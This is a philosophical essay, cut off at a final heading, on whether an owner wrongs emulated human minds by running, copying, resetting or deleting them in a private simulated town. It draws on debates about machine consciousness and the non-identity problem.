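# The ethics of filling a simulation with emulated people chosen for their usefulness

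## What an emulated person is, and the case to be judged

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying the working of a brain into software. A laboratory would scan a particular human brain, build a computer model detailed enough to behave as that brain does, and run it. If the running model has experiences, it is an emulated person. In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a technical roadmap whose definitions the field still uses, Sandberg and Bostrom give several reasons for wanting the technology. Neuroscientists would gain a brain to experiment on, individuals might gain back-up copies of themselves, and copyable brains could have an immense effect on the economy.

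Another use needs only one buyer with enough hardware, who could fill a private simulated world with emulated people, each chosen for what they provide, such as a trained sense of smell or good company. Here, "the owner" means this buyer, who alone controls the hardware, the simulated world and the decision to start or stop everyone in it. Does the owner wrong these people, even if their world is pleasant and nobody in it suffers? Philosophers argued about closely related questions long before anyone thought of scanning brains. They asked whether a person can be worse off for having come into existence, and whether a contented servant has anything to complain of.

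### From a brain to a running program

Emulating a person begins with scanning the brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, which is carried out after death and destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick and photograph each section with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. For a human brain, the images alone would take up 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes at a resolution of 10 nanometres. In this report, "the original" means the person whose brain was scanned and "the scan" means the stored data, which does nothing until somebody starts it.

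A wiring map leaves out much of what makes a brain work. As the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука points out in *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), the map does not give the strength of the signal at each contact or how a contact changes with learning. So the second step is to build a model by adding equations to the map. In a fruit-fly model that a Berkeley group published in 2024, each neuron accumulates current, fires when the current reaches a threshold, and drops back to zero. The number of contacts between two cells sets the weight of their connection. Every neuron has the same threshold and time constants, because nobody can measure these cell by cell. Recordings from a living brain can supply some of the missing values and can also be used to check the finished model.

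Then the computer runs the model, calculating each state of the brain from the one before. A brain without a body would receive no signals, so the software must also simulate a body and its surroundings. In March 2026, the start-up Eon Systems showed a virtual fruit fly whose brain model is connected to a simulated body. According to the company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), an event in the virtual world, such as contact with sugar, activates the matching sensory neurons. The brain model updates, a few of its outputs steer the body, and the body's movement changes what the senses receive next. Brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap treats simulating the surroundings, including smell and taste, as a separate task.

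An emulation reproduces the internal causes of behaviour, whereas a simulation may match outward behaviour by any means. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent one. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The "digital twin" of the human brain that Stanford University announced in November 2026 is not an emulation by this definition. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team will train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. Such imaging cannot resolve single neurons, and a model trained on 100 people's data does not represent any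 particular person.

Sandberg and Bostrom reserve the term "person emulation" for a model that produces the effects of a mind and reproduces one particular mind. An emulated person is the someone who results. They start out with the original's memories, character and skills, up to the moment of the scan, and go on from there with experiences of their own. (Whether they *are* the original is a separate dispute.)

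### How far the work has come

No laboratory is close to emulating a person. Complete wiring maps exist only for small animals, and Eon Systems' fly combines a measured map with a good deal of engineering. Its brain model has about 140,000 neurons and roughly 50 million connections, but the engineers chose by hand how strongly the brain's outputs steer the body, controllers trained to imitate real flies produce the walking, and learning, hormones and states such as hunger are largely missing. The company warns against taking the fly as proof that structure alone can produce an animal's full behaviour. For humans, the largest sample imaged finely enough to show individual synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the brain, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. When it was first released, people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Researchers have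 run a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain, on about 14,000 graphics processors, but they had to estimate its wiring from brain imaging, and it ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* nevertheless describes the first human brain on a computer as "likely in the next few decades". Zanichelli and colleagues, however, say that recording every cell in a living human brain will probably never be possible, so a human emulation would have to infer each cell's behaviour from its structure. Nobody can yet do that reliably, and if it cannot be done, human emulation may be impossible.

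### Moral status

Suppose somebody succeeds anyway, and the running model is conscious. What the owner owes it then depends on its moral status. A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. A vandal who smashes a violin wrongs the people who own it, play it or like to hear it, but not the violin itself. On most views, someone who kicks a dog wrongs the dog, even if it has no owner and nobody is watching. Moral status is distinct from legal rights, which a legislature can grant to a company or withhold from a slave. It also does not settle every question about how a being may be treated. People have moral status, and it is still permissible to employ them or outvote them.

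The Carboncopies Foundation's *Ethics Framework* lists the moral status of emulations and responsibility for their wellbeing among the questions that need answers before the technology matures. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, the philosopher and neuroscientist Anders Sandberg (2014) proposed that people judge the treatment of emulated animals by analogy with real ones. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, quotes him as saying that the best course is to assume that an emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original, and to treat it accordingly. Extended to a human scan, this rule would give an emulated person the standing of any other human being. Some philosophers deny that software could be conscious at all, but everyone else in the debate has to say what an owner may do with a person the owner can copy.

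### What an owner can do with a person made of software

A scan is a file, and its owner can start as many copies of the scanned person as the hardware allows. The copies share one life up to the scan, but they soon diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom expect this to happen through noise and through the chaotic dynamics that brains probably contain, and the copies will also have different experiences.

People can also share files. The fly's wiring map is free to download, and Троицкий вариант — Наука reports that people promptly ran it in Minecraft, tried to make it play Doom and connected it to a Nintendo gamepad. This was harmless fun with an insect's wiring, but it shows how easily someone who has the data can decide what sort of world the creature lives in.

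The owner controls how fast an emulated person runs. On Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, an emulation can count as successful even if it runs faster or slower than the brain it copies. Subjective time, meaning time as the emulated person lives it, is clock time multiplied by running speed, so a person running at twenty times normal speed lives through twenty days in one day of clock time. Such a speed assumes far better hardware, given how slowly the human-scale models run. The owner also decides how much run-time each person gets, meaning how much computing time is spent actually running them.

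An owner can pause, reset or delete an emulated person. Pausing stops the person and saves their latest state so that they can resume later, and to them no time will seem to have passed. Resetting returns them to an earlier saved state and erases everything since. Deletion stops a copy for good and erases its latest state, whether or not the owner keeps the original scan. Researchers already do something similar with brain models. In 2025 a team ran a model of a mouse's cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* puts the model at nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. One attraction of such a model, according to Рамблер's *Ученые воспроизвели кору головного мозга на компьютере*, is that scientists can halt it, alter its settings and repeat a run. No one supposes that this harms anybody. If the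 model were a person, the same commands would raise the questions of when it is right to "kill" or "revive" an emulation and what it means to end one version while others keep running, both of which are listed in Cision's *Can software suffer?*, the publisher's summary of Sandberg's paper.

Editing a person means changing the model itself, for instance to dull a memory or remove a wish to leave, and it is harder than running, copying or deleting one. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that one could emulate a brain without understanding it, given a full inventory of its parts and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. Copying and deleting need no more understanding than that. But to remove a wish, someone must know which connections carry it and what else those connections do. So there could well be a long period in which owners can run people but cannot reliably redesign them,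 and an owner who wants a person with particular traits would have to find someone who already has them.

### Choosing people for what they provide

Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, ask whom to emulate first and propose criteria much like those for choosing astronauts, from which they borrow. The candidate is a volunteer between 21 and 65 who gives informed consent. The criteria exclude anyone with a brain injury, a serious psychiatric diagnosis or a conviction for violence, as well as relatives of the research team, who might feel pressed to volunteer. The candidate should also be kind, friendly and averse to conflict, partly so that the emulation will be likeable. Applicants would fill in a form and then take a set of tests, made somewhat tedious on purpose to discourage the half-hearted. The finalists would live with one another and with the researchers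 for as long as the budget allowed, while the researchers observed their behavior and taught them skills that would improve the upload.

Feygin and colleagues consider usefulness early in choosing whom to emulate, though they do not rank people by it. They would first decide what the emulation is meant to accomplish, then add the skills it needs for that purpose to their general criteria. They also prefer talents that programmers would find hard to supply in other ways. Because software can already do mathematics, they put a gift for finding new problems and for dealing with people ahead of spatial reasoning. They hope for a large team of scientists made up of fast copies of one person, who would not need to eat or sleep.

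Most of these criteria protect either the donor or the public. Feygin and colleagues deserve credit for insisting on volunteers, but the person who volunteers is the original, not the emulation who will do the work. The emulation's own interests hardly come up until the end of the paper, which leaves two questions open: whether it is ethical to terminate an emulation that stops working because it no longer sees the point, and whether a contract between the original and the researchers binds an emulation that had no part in signing it.

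The owner of a private simulation might want labour, social or sensory value as well as science. Labour value is the worth of what a person produces, such as a proof, a design or a set of accounts. Social value comes from the person's company, including their talk, their affection and the pleasure of being known by them. Sensory value comes from perceiving what few others can, as a trained taster does with wine. The criteria of Feygin and colleagues cover labour value and, through likeability, some social value, but not sensory value.

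These kinds of value give an owner different reasons for using the controls. An owner who values emulated people for their labour or fine perception gains from copying them and speeding them up, because more people running faster get through more samples or proofs in a given time. That owner will therefore be drawn to mass copying followed by deletion. An owner who wants company gains almost nothing from copies or speed. A biological owner can hold a conversation only with somebody who runs at about the owner's own pace, and a second copy of the same friend adds little. But the friend becomes worse company over time, as he runs through his stories, grows bored, or comes to know the owner too well, so this owner will be drawn to the reset.

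### The perfumer and the storyteller

The following example is constructed. Nobody has done any of this, and no human scan exists from which anybody could.

An owner fills a simulated town with thirty people started from an archive of scans, counting copies of the same scan only once. The owner picked each person for something that person provides.

One of them is a perfumer, whom the owner chose for her ability to tell smells apart and remember them. Her scan preserves what she learned in years of training, but it covers only her brain, so the owner's software has to imitate the smell receptors in her nose. The owner runs 50 copies of her at 20 times normal speed for one day, then deletes them all but keeps her scan in the archive.

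Another is a storyteller, whom the owner chose for his company. He runs as one copy at normal speed for ten years. The owner resets him every month so that he never tires of the owner. As a result, he never knows the owner for longer than a month.

Nobody in the town is in pain. The houses are comfortable, the perfumer enjoys her work, the storyteller enjoys an audience, and the owner is polite to both. Without these assumptions the example would be too easy, since almost every moral theory condemns a private torture chamber for reasons unrelated to using people. The example deliberately leaves open whether the perfumer and the storyteller were told, before their scans, what the archive was for, and whether their copies know what they are and what will happen to them. Some of the arguments depend on these points.

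Some argue that the owner wrongs nobody because the emulated townspeople aren't conscious. Among those who accept that they are conscious, some hold that a good life justifies its own creation, whatever the owner's motive. Others object to making people for use at all, however well they live, or to the owner's unchecked power over them. They disagree most sharply about whether the original's consent can stand in for the copy's, how to weigh fifty short, fast lives against one long one, and what a person loses when paused, reset or deleted.

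## The view that there is no one to wrong

If the perfumer's fifty copies feel nothing, the owner who deletes them no more wrongs anyone than someone who closes a spreadsheet does. An owner who takes this view can grant that emulations do everything the originals would have done, and deny only that doing it requires consciousness.

### Rain and chess

John Searle made the classic argument for this position in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). A computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet, because the program only manipulates numbers that stand for water. Searle thought that, similarly, a program that calculates what every neuron will do next describes the brain's activity without producing consciousness. In his view, the biology of the brain causes consciousness, much as the biology of the stomach causes digestion.

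Searle considered a case close to an emulation, in which a man opens and shuts valves in a network of water pipes. Each connection stands for a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain, and the system produces the right Chinese answers. According to Searle, neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, although the network has the same formal structure as the speaker's brain. He allowed that a machine with the same causal powers as a brain might be conscious, but denied that running the right program could give it those powers.

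Searle's argument does not depend on emulation failing. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional tests to guide complex “fidelity“ tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, see no fundamental reason why a simulation of an individual brain could not behave just like the biological original, and Searle could agree. But the rainstorm example favors his conclusion. A program that simulates a chess player really does play chess. The two sides disagree about whether consciousness is more like rain or more like chess, and someone on Searle's side needs a reason to think it is like rain.

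Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, considers whether three current theories of consciousness pose a difficulty for emulation, and finds that two do not. On the higher-order thought theory, a mental state becomes conscious when the person has a thought about it. On the global workspace theory, a state is conscious when many other processes, such as reasoning and speech, can use it. Both theories define consciousness by a function, which silicon might also perform. The third, the biological theory, ties consciousness to the specific hardware of the brain, where signals alternate between electrical and chemical form. If it is true, only machines with the right biology can be conscious.

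The philosopher Ned Block defends the biological theory with an experiment that George Sperling published in 1960. Sperling's subjects briefly saw three rows of four letters. If a cue given after the letters vanished told them which row to report, they could name three or four letters from that row, whichever it was. Without a cue, they could name only three or four of the twelve. They seem to have seen all the letters but had access to only a few. If so, Block argues, a state can be conscious without being available for report, and theories that define consciousness by its function are wrong. Others dispute that reading of the experiment.

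Mandelbaum adds evidence about chemistry. A wiring map leaves out serotonin, dopamine, hormones and many other substances that change how neurons behave. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, such substances act on every neuron and every synapse. Drugs can put a person to sleep or make them hallucinate, probably without altering any connections. This is good evidence that wiring is not enough, but it does not rule out software, since a modeller could add the chemistry to the model. Mandelbaum acknowledges this and points out that it would make emulation far harder to achieve. He does not claim that the biological theory is true, only that it is one of the few theories still viable. An owner who relied on it would be deleting the perfumer's copies because of a theory that might be true.

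If the emulations feel nothing, the town might also be useless to its owner. Mandelbaum suspects that wanting something involves feeling a certain way, in which case an emulation that felt nothing would want nothing and do nothing of its own accord. The economist Robin Hanson, in *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, replies that an emulation by definition has the same inputs and outputs as the brain it copies. It would do the job and claim to have feelings, and employers have never needed to know whether their employees' motives are real. A reader commenting on Hanson's post objects that Mandelbaum means an emulation of the wiring alone, which might well behave differently from the original. Hanson seems to be right about a complete emulation, but this leaves the owner unable to tell from a perfumer's behavior whether she is conscious, since she would work equally well if she felt nothing.

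### What can be copied and restored

*AIs are not people* (Belrose, 2026) argues that software can never be conscious because people can copy it, reset it and repeat it endlessly. A living thing organises itself, keeps learning and forgetting, and cannot return to an earlier state. For such creatures, Belrose writes, "there is no pause button". On this view, history matters because it is all that distinguishes a real banknote from a perfect counterfeit, and material matters because some materials, such as breadsticks, cannot support a bridge.

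Belrose, a former AI researcher, writes about AI in general, and part of the argument fits emulations badly. Belrose objects that engineers impose a computer's design from above, but nobody designs an emulation's mind. Its structure comes from a brain that grew, learned and forgot for decades.

The point about copying and resetting does apply to emulated people, since the owner can do both. An essay from the Soliton Group applies it to biological brains. If somebody could copy a brain, let each copy wake for one interaction, then destroy it and make the next from the same pattern, we would probably not conclude from the copies' number or short lives that they felt nothing. The same difficulty arises if the owner never resets the storyteller, who then lives through his ten years once, in order, accumulating experiences as anyone does. If the mere existence of a reset button made him unconscious,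 disconnecting the button would make him conscious without changing anything in him.

Belrose answers that the real problem is having a program at all. But then the argument no longer depends on copying and returns to Searle's question of whether running a program can produce a mind. Belrose also warns that if people believe in conscious AI, they will start to think there is a duty to replace humanity with digital minds that are cheaper to maintain. That would be a reason to regret the belief, but not evidence that it is false.

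### One neuron at a time

The opposing view is the substrate-independence thesis, on which consciousness depends on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) assert in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that any system with the right computational structures and processes can have conscious experiences, that silicon processors could produce them as well as neurons, and that "[s]ufficiently high-fidelity human brain emulations would be conscious". They compare being emulated to waking from a coma.

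Bostrom and Shulman also propose a moral principle, that two beings with the same functions and the same experience have the same moral status even if they are made of different materials. Belrose rejects it, along with a similar principle about how beings come into existence. The moral principle applies only to beings whose experience is already the same, so it cannot establish that an emulation is conscious. The thesis would have to establish that, and Bostrom and Shulman, who propose all this tentatively, mostly leave the argument for it to the philosopher David Chalmers.

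Chalmers asks what would happen if somebody replaced a brain gradually. Take the perfumer before her scan, awake and smelling bergamot.

1. A surgeon replaces one of her neurons with a chip that takes in the same signals and sends out the same signals at the same moments. The neighbouring neurons carry on as before, so she says and does what she would have said and done anyway.
2. The surgeon repeats this until no neurons are left. At every stage she behaves as she always did, and if someone asks about the bergamot she still calls it bright and slightly bitter.
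3. Suppose that by the end she experiences nothing. Then her experience must have gone either suddenly or gradually.
4. If it went suddenly, one chip among 86 billion took away everything, although the chips before it had taken away nothing. It is hard to believe that so much could hang on one cell.
5. If it went gradually, there was a time when the smell was faint and she sincerely described it as strong. She was not lying or confused, and her mind worked as well as ever, yet she was badly wrong about what she was experiencing at that very moment.
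6. Chalmers finds both outcomes implausible and concludes that she would have kept her experience throughout.

This argument concerns whether the result is conscious, not whether it is still her, so it doesn't matter that a real scan would destroy the brain instead of replacing it piece by piece. A defender of the biological theory will object to the first step. If chemistry matters, the chip must release and respond to the right substances, and perhaps only a living cell can do that. Searle objected to the fifth step. He thought a patient might notice the experience fading while their mouth kept reporting that all was well. Chalmers answers that the chips do everything the neurons did, so nothing is left over to do the noticing. Sperling's letters give the sceptic slightly more support. If people experience more than they can report, some of that surplus could fade without changing anyone's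 description, but this falls far short of showing that a whole smell could disappear without anyone remarking on it.

The surgeon's chips also differ from the owner's computer. The billions of chips physically act on one another, whereas an ordinary computer calculates their states from stored numbers. This difference could be decisive under integrated information theory, which measures consciousness by how a system's physical parts affect one another. Bostrom and Shulman reject the theory because it lets a system have any amount of consciousness, whatever its psychological capacities. The replacement argument does not refute such views, but anyone who denies that the chip-brained perfumer is conscious must accept that a clear-headed person could be wrong about nearly everything she feels.

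### Sixty-seven opinions

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 about digital minds, which they defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The respondents included 18 digital-minds researchers, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The other four claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad recruited them through digital-minds research groups, academic networks, AI organisations and their own professional contacts, and by approaching people who had published on consciousness and AI welfare.

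The median estimates were a 90 per cent chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73 per cent chance that anyone will ever create one. Respondents thought brain simulations were the kind of system most likely to be capable of experience, but they expected the first digital minds to be machine-learning systems.

People who consider the whole idea a mistake seldom join a digital-minds research group, and Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. The 90 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of what neuroscientists or philosophers in general believe, and even a representative sample would measure belief, not the truth about consciousness. The question was also about what is possible in principle, so a respondent could answer 100 per cent and still doubt that a particular emulation, with half its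 chemistry inferred, feels anything. The survey does show that scepticism of Searle's kind is a minority view among people who have chosen to work on the subject, and that most of these people are still not certain that digital minds are possible.

### Acting without knowing

The owner has to decide how to treat the townspeople before philosophers agree on whether they can be wronged. Sandberg's rule for emulated animals, the principle of analogy, has a counterpart for people. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* he says that a suffering human emulation is as bad as a suffering human, and that if we doubt whether emulated people feel or deserve rights, "it is better to assume they do".

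This is reasonable because the two mistakes are so unequal. An owner who respects a program that isn't conscious wastes some electricity and gives up some convenience. But suppose there is only a one-in-ten chance that the perfumer's copies are conscious. Because the copies are all alike, an owner who deletes them runs a one-in-ten risk of deleting fifty people, and nobody would let a demolition firm blow up a building at that risk.

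Caution has drawbacks too. Caviola and Saad cite Joanna Bryson and colleagues for the worry that concern for machines may come at the expense of human interests, and Carissa Véliz for the worry that it may let people escape responsibility for harm done by their algorithms. Both worries are serious for a society full of machines that make claims on it, but weaker for a private town, which its owner can do without.

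A more troublesome objection is that the principle gives the owner no guidance on whether to pause an emulation or run fifty copies of it, because nobody has ever had to make such decisions about a human being. The principle may also understate what can go wrong. Sandberg himself expects that early scans could be flawed and produce brain-damaged emulations, which researchers would have a duty to look after and might have no right to switch off. Such an emulation could suffer in ways the healthy original never did.

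The philosopher Thomas Metzinger goes further in response to the same danger and calls for an outright ban on research into artificial consciousness. In a passage that Gizmodo quotes, he likens the first conscious machines to severely impaired infants engineered deliberately, which no ethics committee in a democratic country would approve. The machines would have many deficits, would experience them, and would have no one to represent them on any committee. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) explains that the scale of the suffering could be enormous because researchers might cause it through an engineering error and, unable to tell when a system has become conscious or what its consciousness is like, would not know that there was anything to stop. John Basl shares Metzinger's worry but proposes milder precautions. Metzinger gives suffering special weight in his ethics, but *The problem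 of artificial suffering*, a summary of his case, maintains that the argument holds on most theories that judge acts by their consequences.

Metzinger's argument is most persuasive for minds so strange that nobody could recognise their pain, whereas a faithful emulation of the perfumer could say that her head hurt. But no laboratory will produce a faithful emulation at the first attempt. The pleasant town would come only after a series of failures, which the ban is meant to prevent. Critics reply that the ban would also prevent any good lives that emulated people might have had. Caviola and Saad asked their respondents about a moratorium on digital minds until 2040 and got mixed answers that leaned slightly in favour. Supporters said that it would buy time to prepare. Opponents feared that it would also delay protective measures, and that the first digital minds would then arrive when more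 was at stake.

### Characters with nobody inside

An owner could try to avoid the problem by filling the town with characters that feel nothing. Bostrom and Shulman hold that if a system can imitate suffering without being conscious, it could be an acceptable substitute for a character who is supposed to suffer, though some might still object to the appearance of cruelty. They would also permit a contented digital actor to play the part, but the actor would be another person the owner is using.

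A substitute without consciousness looks feasible for the perfumer's work. The owner wants to know whether two samples smell alike, or which of them has gone off. Chemical sensors and a program trained on many people's judgements could in principle answer that correctly without enjoying any scent. The perfumer's taste would be harder to replace, because whether a new blend is beautiful depends on how it strikes somebody, but a program might learn to predict even that. Stories do not require a conscious storyteller either. Many people may also accept a companion that isn't conscious. Belrose observes that a growing number already use chatbots in place of romantic relationships.

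It is much harder to check that a character is empty. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Nonperson predicate*, describes a test for AI systems that might accidentally create and discard people while modelling them. For any program, the test returns either "Don't know" or "Definitely not a person". It may return "Don't know" for any number of harmless programs, but it must never clear a person. This is less demanding than a theory of consciousness, since the test only has to identify some programs that are certainly not people. A test that cleared only rocks would meet this standard but would not be useful. *Mindcrime introduction* points out that a useful test would have to clear models of humans that are good enough for the task, and Yudkowsky expects that an AI system under pressure to make its models accurate would find any loophole in the test.

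The owner would therefore get the clearest results for the simplest characters. A program that sorts smells and remembers nothing might pass. A companion who remembers the owner's childhood, takes offence and makes up again is much closer to a model of a human being, and the result would probably be "Don't know". The owner also could not start from the storyteller's scan and remove the experience, because nobody would know what to take out. Asking the characters whether they have experiences would not help much either. Caviola and Saad's respondents expected only a minority of systems to be systematically wrong about this, in either direction, but even a small share of a large population would be many characters.

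The game designer Richard Bartle tries to avoid the problem in a 2022 article on the University of Essex website. He writes that if the game characters of the future are just "bits in a database", we owe them no more moral concern than we owe characters in a word processor. But he thinks the question is moot, because designers who create characters to be free-thinking beings must treat them as such, however they look from outside. This rule applies to an owner who starts a human scan, since the reason for using a scan is to get what the person had. It does not absolve an owner who meant to make an empty character, because a designer could produce a mind by accident.

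Suppose, though, that a reliable test showed that the storyteller's replacement felt nothing. An owner who wanted amusing evenings would have lost nothing, but one who wanted to be known and liked would have lost the point of the arrangement, because a character that feels nothing cannot like anyone. Perhaps the owner could forget this for hours at a time, as readers do with the people in novels. But an owner who rejects the replacement because there is nobody there must think that the emulated storyteller is somebody, and cannot go on resetting him every month on the ground that he isn't.

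## The view that a good life justifies the creation

Suppose the storyteller is conscious, likes his house and loves an audience. If someone accuses the owner of wronging the storyteller by creating him, the owner can answer that the storyteller would otherwise never have lived and is glad to be alive. This defence has five steps.

1. If the owner had not started the scan, this emulated person would never have existed.
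2. The person's life in the town is worth living.
3. So creating them did not make them worse off, and it makes nobody else worse off either.
4. An act that makes nobody worse off than they would otherwise have been is not wrong.
5. So the owner did nothing wrong in creating them.

The argument applies whatever the owner's reason for wanting the storyteller. Parents have had children to help on the farm or to carry on the family name, and few people think they wronged those children, provided they looked after them. If the argument works, it is no worse to create people for their sense of smell or their conversation. In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) states a similar argument about artificial servants in order to reject it. He uses "person-affecting principle" for the idea that an act can be wrong only if it leaves somebody worse off. Here, "the welfare premise" means the claim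 that life in the town is worth living.

### The girl who does not wait

The argument draws on the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A fourteen-year-old girl decides to have a baby. She is too young to look after the child well, so he gets a poor start in life. Every person grows from one particular egg and sperm, so if she had waited ten years, she would have had a different child and this one would never have existed. His life is hard at first but worth living, so her decision not to wait did not leave him worse off. Most people still think she had a good reason to wait, but it is difficult to find anyone she has wronged.

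Parfit thought such choices could still be wrong. He suggested that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than the others would have been. This principle explains what is wrong with the girl's choice without identifying anyone she harmed. But it does not apply to an owner who would otherwise have created nobody.

Bales distinguishes two ways to defend the claim that creation leaves the created person no worse off. Some philosophers hold that existing cannot be better or worse for someone than never existing, because the two cannot be compared. Others hold that they can be compared and that a joyful life is at least as good as no life. An owner who takes the first view cannot claim to have done the storyteller a favour. That owner must also admit that a person created for a life of agony is no worse off than if they had never existed,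 so the person-affecting principle would permit the torture chamber. To avoid this, the owner needs another principle that forbids creating miserable people. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes views of this kind, on which there is no duty to create happy people but a strong reason not to create people whose lives are not worth living.

Parfit's puzzle also fits emulated people less well than it fits babies. The girl cannot give her actual child a better start by waiting, but the owner can give the storyteller a better life by starting the same scan and never resetting him. Bales's artificial servants have no such alternative, because a system built without the wish to serve would have such a different psychology that it would presumably be a different system. The storyteller's psychology comes from his scan, so he is the same man on his first morning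 whatever the owner plans. The owner has therefore given him the worse of two lives he could have had.

The owner can reply that the storyteller would not have existed without the resets, because the owner would not have bothered to create him. This may well be true, but the owner chose to make it true, whereas the girl did not choose how human reproduction works. Even if the argument succeeds, it can excuse only starting the scan. By the end of the first month the storyteller exists, and the owner can make him worse off in the same way as any other existing person.

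### Whether the lives would be good

*The Age of Em* (2016), by Robin Hanson, the economist who replied to Mandelbaum, is the fullest attempt to imagine how emulated people would live. Hanson expects employers to copy the most productive workers until wages fall to roughly the cost of the hardware. Most emulated people would then be poor and spend most of their waking time at work. He thinks their lives could still be worth living, because they need never be hungry, ill or in severe pain, a handsome virtual house would cost almost nothing, and employers would favour people who cope well with such a life. Hanson has also long argued that poverty does not make a life worthless, since most of our ancestors lived close to subsistence.

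These are predictions about a labour market, where an employer whose workers broke down would lose business to one whose workers did not. The owner of a private town has no competitors and could be more generous than Hanson's employers, or much less. Hanson makes it plausible that a hard-working emulated life could be a good one, but his predictions don't show that the perfumer's life will be.

In *Reality+*, Chalmers asks when it is permissible to create a simulation. He thinks that simulating galaxies or plants raises few moral problems and that the difficulties begin with minds. Since he thinks accurately simulated human beings are conscious, he holds that it would be wrong to kill five of them to save one ordinary person. He also finds it implausible that people count for less because their simulation is brief, which is relevant to a perfumer who lives for twenty days of subjective time.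 In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *David Chalmers on Reality+* (2022), he adds that nobody should create such beings indiscriminately and turn them off. This leaves room for careful creation, and an owner who picks thirty people one by one is hardly indiscriminate, but starting fifty perfumers for a day's work comes close to what Chalmers objects to.

Chalmers argues in *Précis of Reality+* that life in a virtual world about as complex as ours is roughly as valuable as ordinary life. He reasons that it is roughly equal in value to life on a planet that engineers have made habitable, which is itself roughly as valuable as ordinary life. This seems right as an answer to people who think that anything virtual is fake. But the settlers would have a whole planet, while the thirty residents of the owner's town have nowhere else to go.

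Chalmers also believes that a good life takes more than good experiences. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he considers someone who badly wants a faithful partner, has an unfaithful one and dies happy without finding out. He thinks this person's life would have been better with a faithful partner, even if every experience had been the same. The storyteller is in a similar position. Each month he believes he is getting to know someone new, who is hearing his stories for the first time and may become a friend. By the tenth year, the owner has been through this nearly 120 times. If the storyteller wants friends who will know him for years, his life is going worse than he thinks, however much applause he gets.

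Whether an emulated man has a good life may also depend on the people he left behind. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*, warns that people in a small or brief simulation could not count on much of what they care about existing, since that would depend on contingencies beyond their control. Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, replies that small simulations are harder to build than they look. If a man in a simulated New York remembers a long video call with a friend in California, something had to generate the details of that memory, and the obvious way is to simulate the friend and California as well.

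The owner does not face that difficulty, because the storyteller's memories come from the original's real life. His sister exists, or did, and he remembers her accurately, but she isn't in the town and he can't call her. Schwitzgebel's point about dependence also applies directly to the town, which lasts only as long as the owner pays for it. Schwitzgebel adds that anything bad in a simulated world would seem to reflect the cruelty or callousness of whoever made it. Once the storyteller knew he was in a simulation, he could hardly blame bad luck for his sister's absence.

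His life may still be worth living. Plenty of people with false friends and insecure homes are glad to be alive. But the welfare premise requires so little that a life can satisfy it while being much worse than it could easily have been.

### Wrongs that leave nobody worse off

Even if the lives are good, the owner still needs the person-affecting principle. Part of its appeal comes from a slogan of the philosopher Jan Narveson, which Shulman and Bostrom quote: "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people." They point out that if we have duties only to people who already exist, as a strict version holds, we have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, and we may have a reason not to if doing so is expensive for the living. Most people would reject a principle with that result, though they might accept a weaker one that gives some extra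 weight to existing people.

Bales thinks everyday examples refute the principle. It can be wrong to break a promise or tell a lie even if nobody ends up worse off. In one example, a man changes his wife's order at a restaurant while she is in the restroom, because he thinks she should have chosen something healthier. She may be no worse off, and might even be healthier, but he has taken away a choice that was hers. Bales concludes that an act can be wrong because it impairs somebody's autonomy, meaning their ability to govern their own life, even if it doesn't leave them worse off overall.

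Another kind of example involves risk. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, assume that someone can do wrong by taking an undue moral risk even if no harm results. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still done something wrong. Before starting thirty scans, the owner cannot be sure that the perfumer will tolerate confinement or that the storyteller will not be homesick. Even if everyone turns out to be content, the owner may have done wrong by taking that risk.

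The claim that nobody else loses can also be false. Bradley and Saad imagine an emulation called Emma, whose makers combine the scans of thousands of volunteers. Before her mind works even roughly, she goes through the equivalent of several million years of disordered processing, in a state like dreaming or psychosis. An owner who buys a finished perfumer has also paid for the flawed versions that came before her, and their lives may not have been worth living.

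However, a defender of the owner has a good reply to the restaurant case. The wife existed before her husband changed the order, and the choice of dinner was already hers. Likewise, if you break a promise to someone, they already had a claim to what you promised. The storyteller had no claims before the owner started him, because he did not exist. So the defender can replace the person-affecting principle with a narrower one, that *creating* someone is not wrong if their life is worth living and nobody else is worse off. A counterexample to this principle would have to involve creating a person.

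### The child conceived for sale

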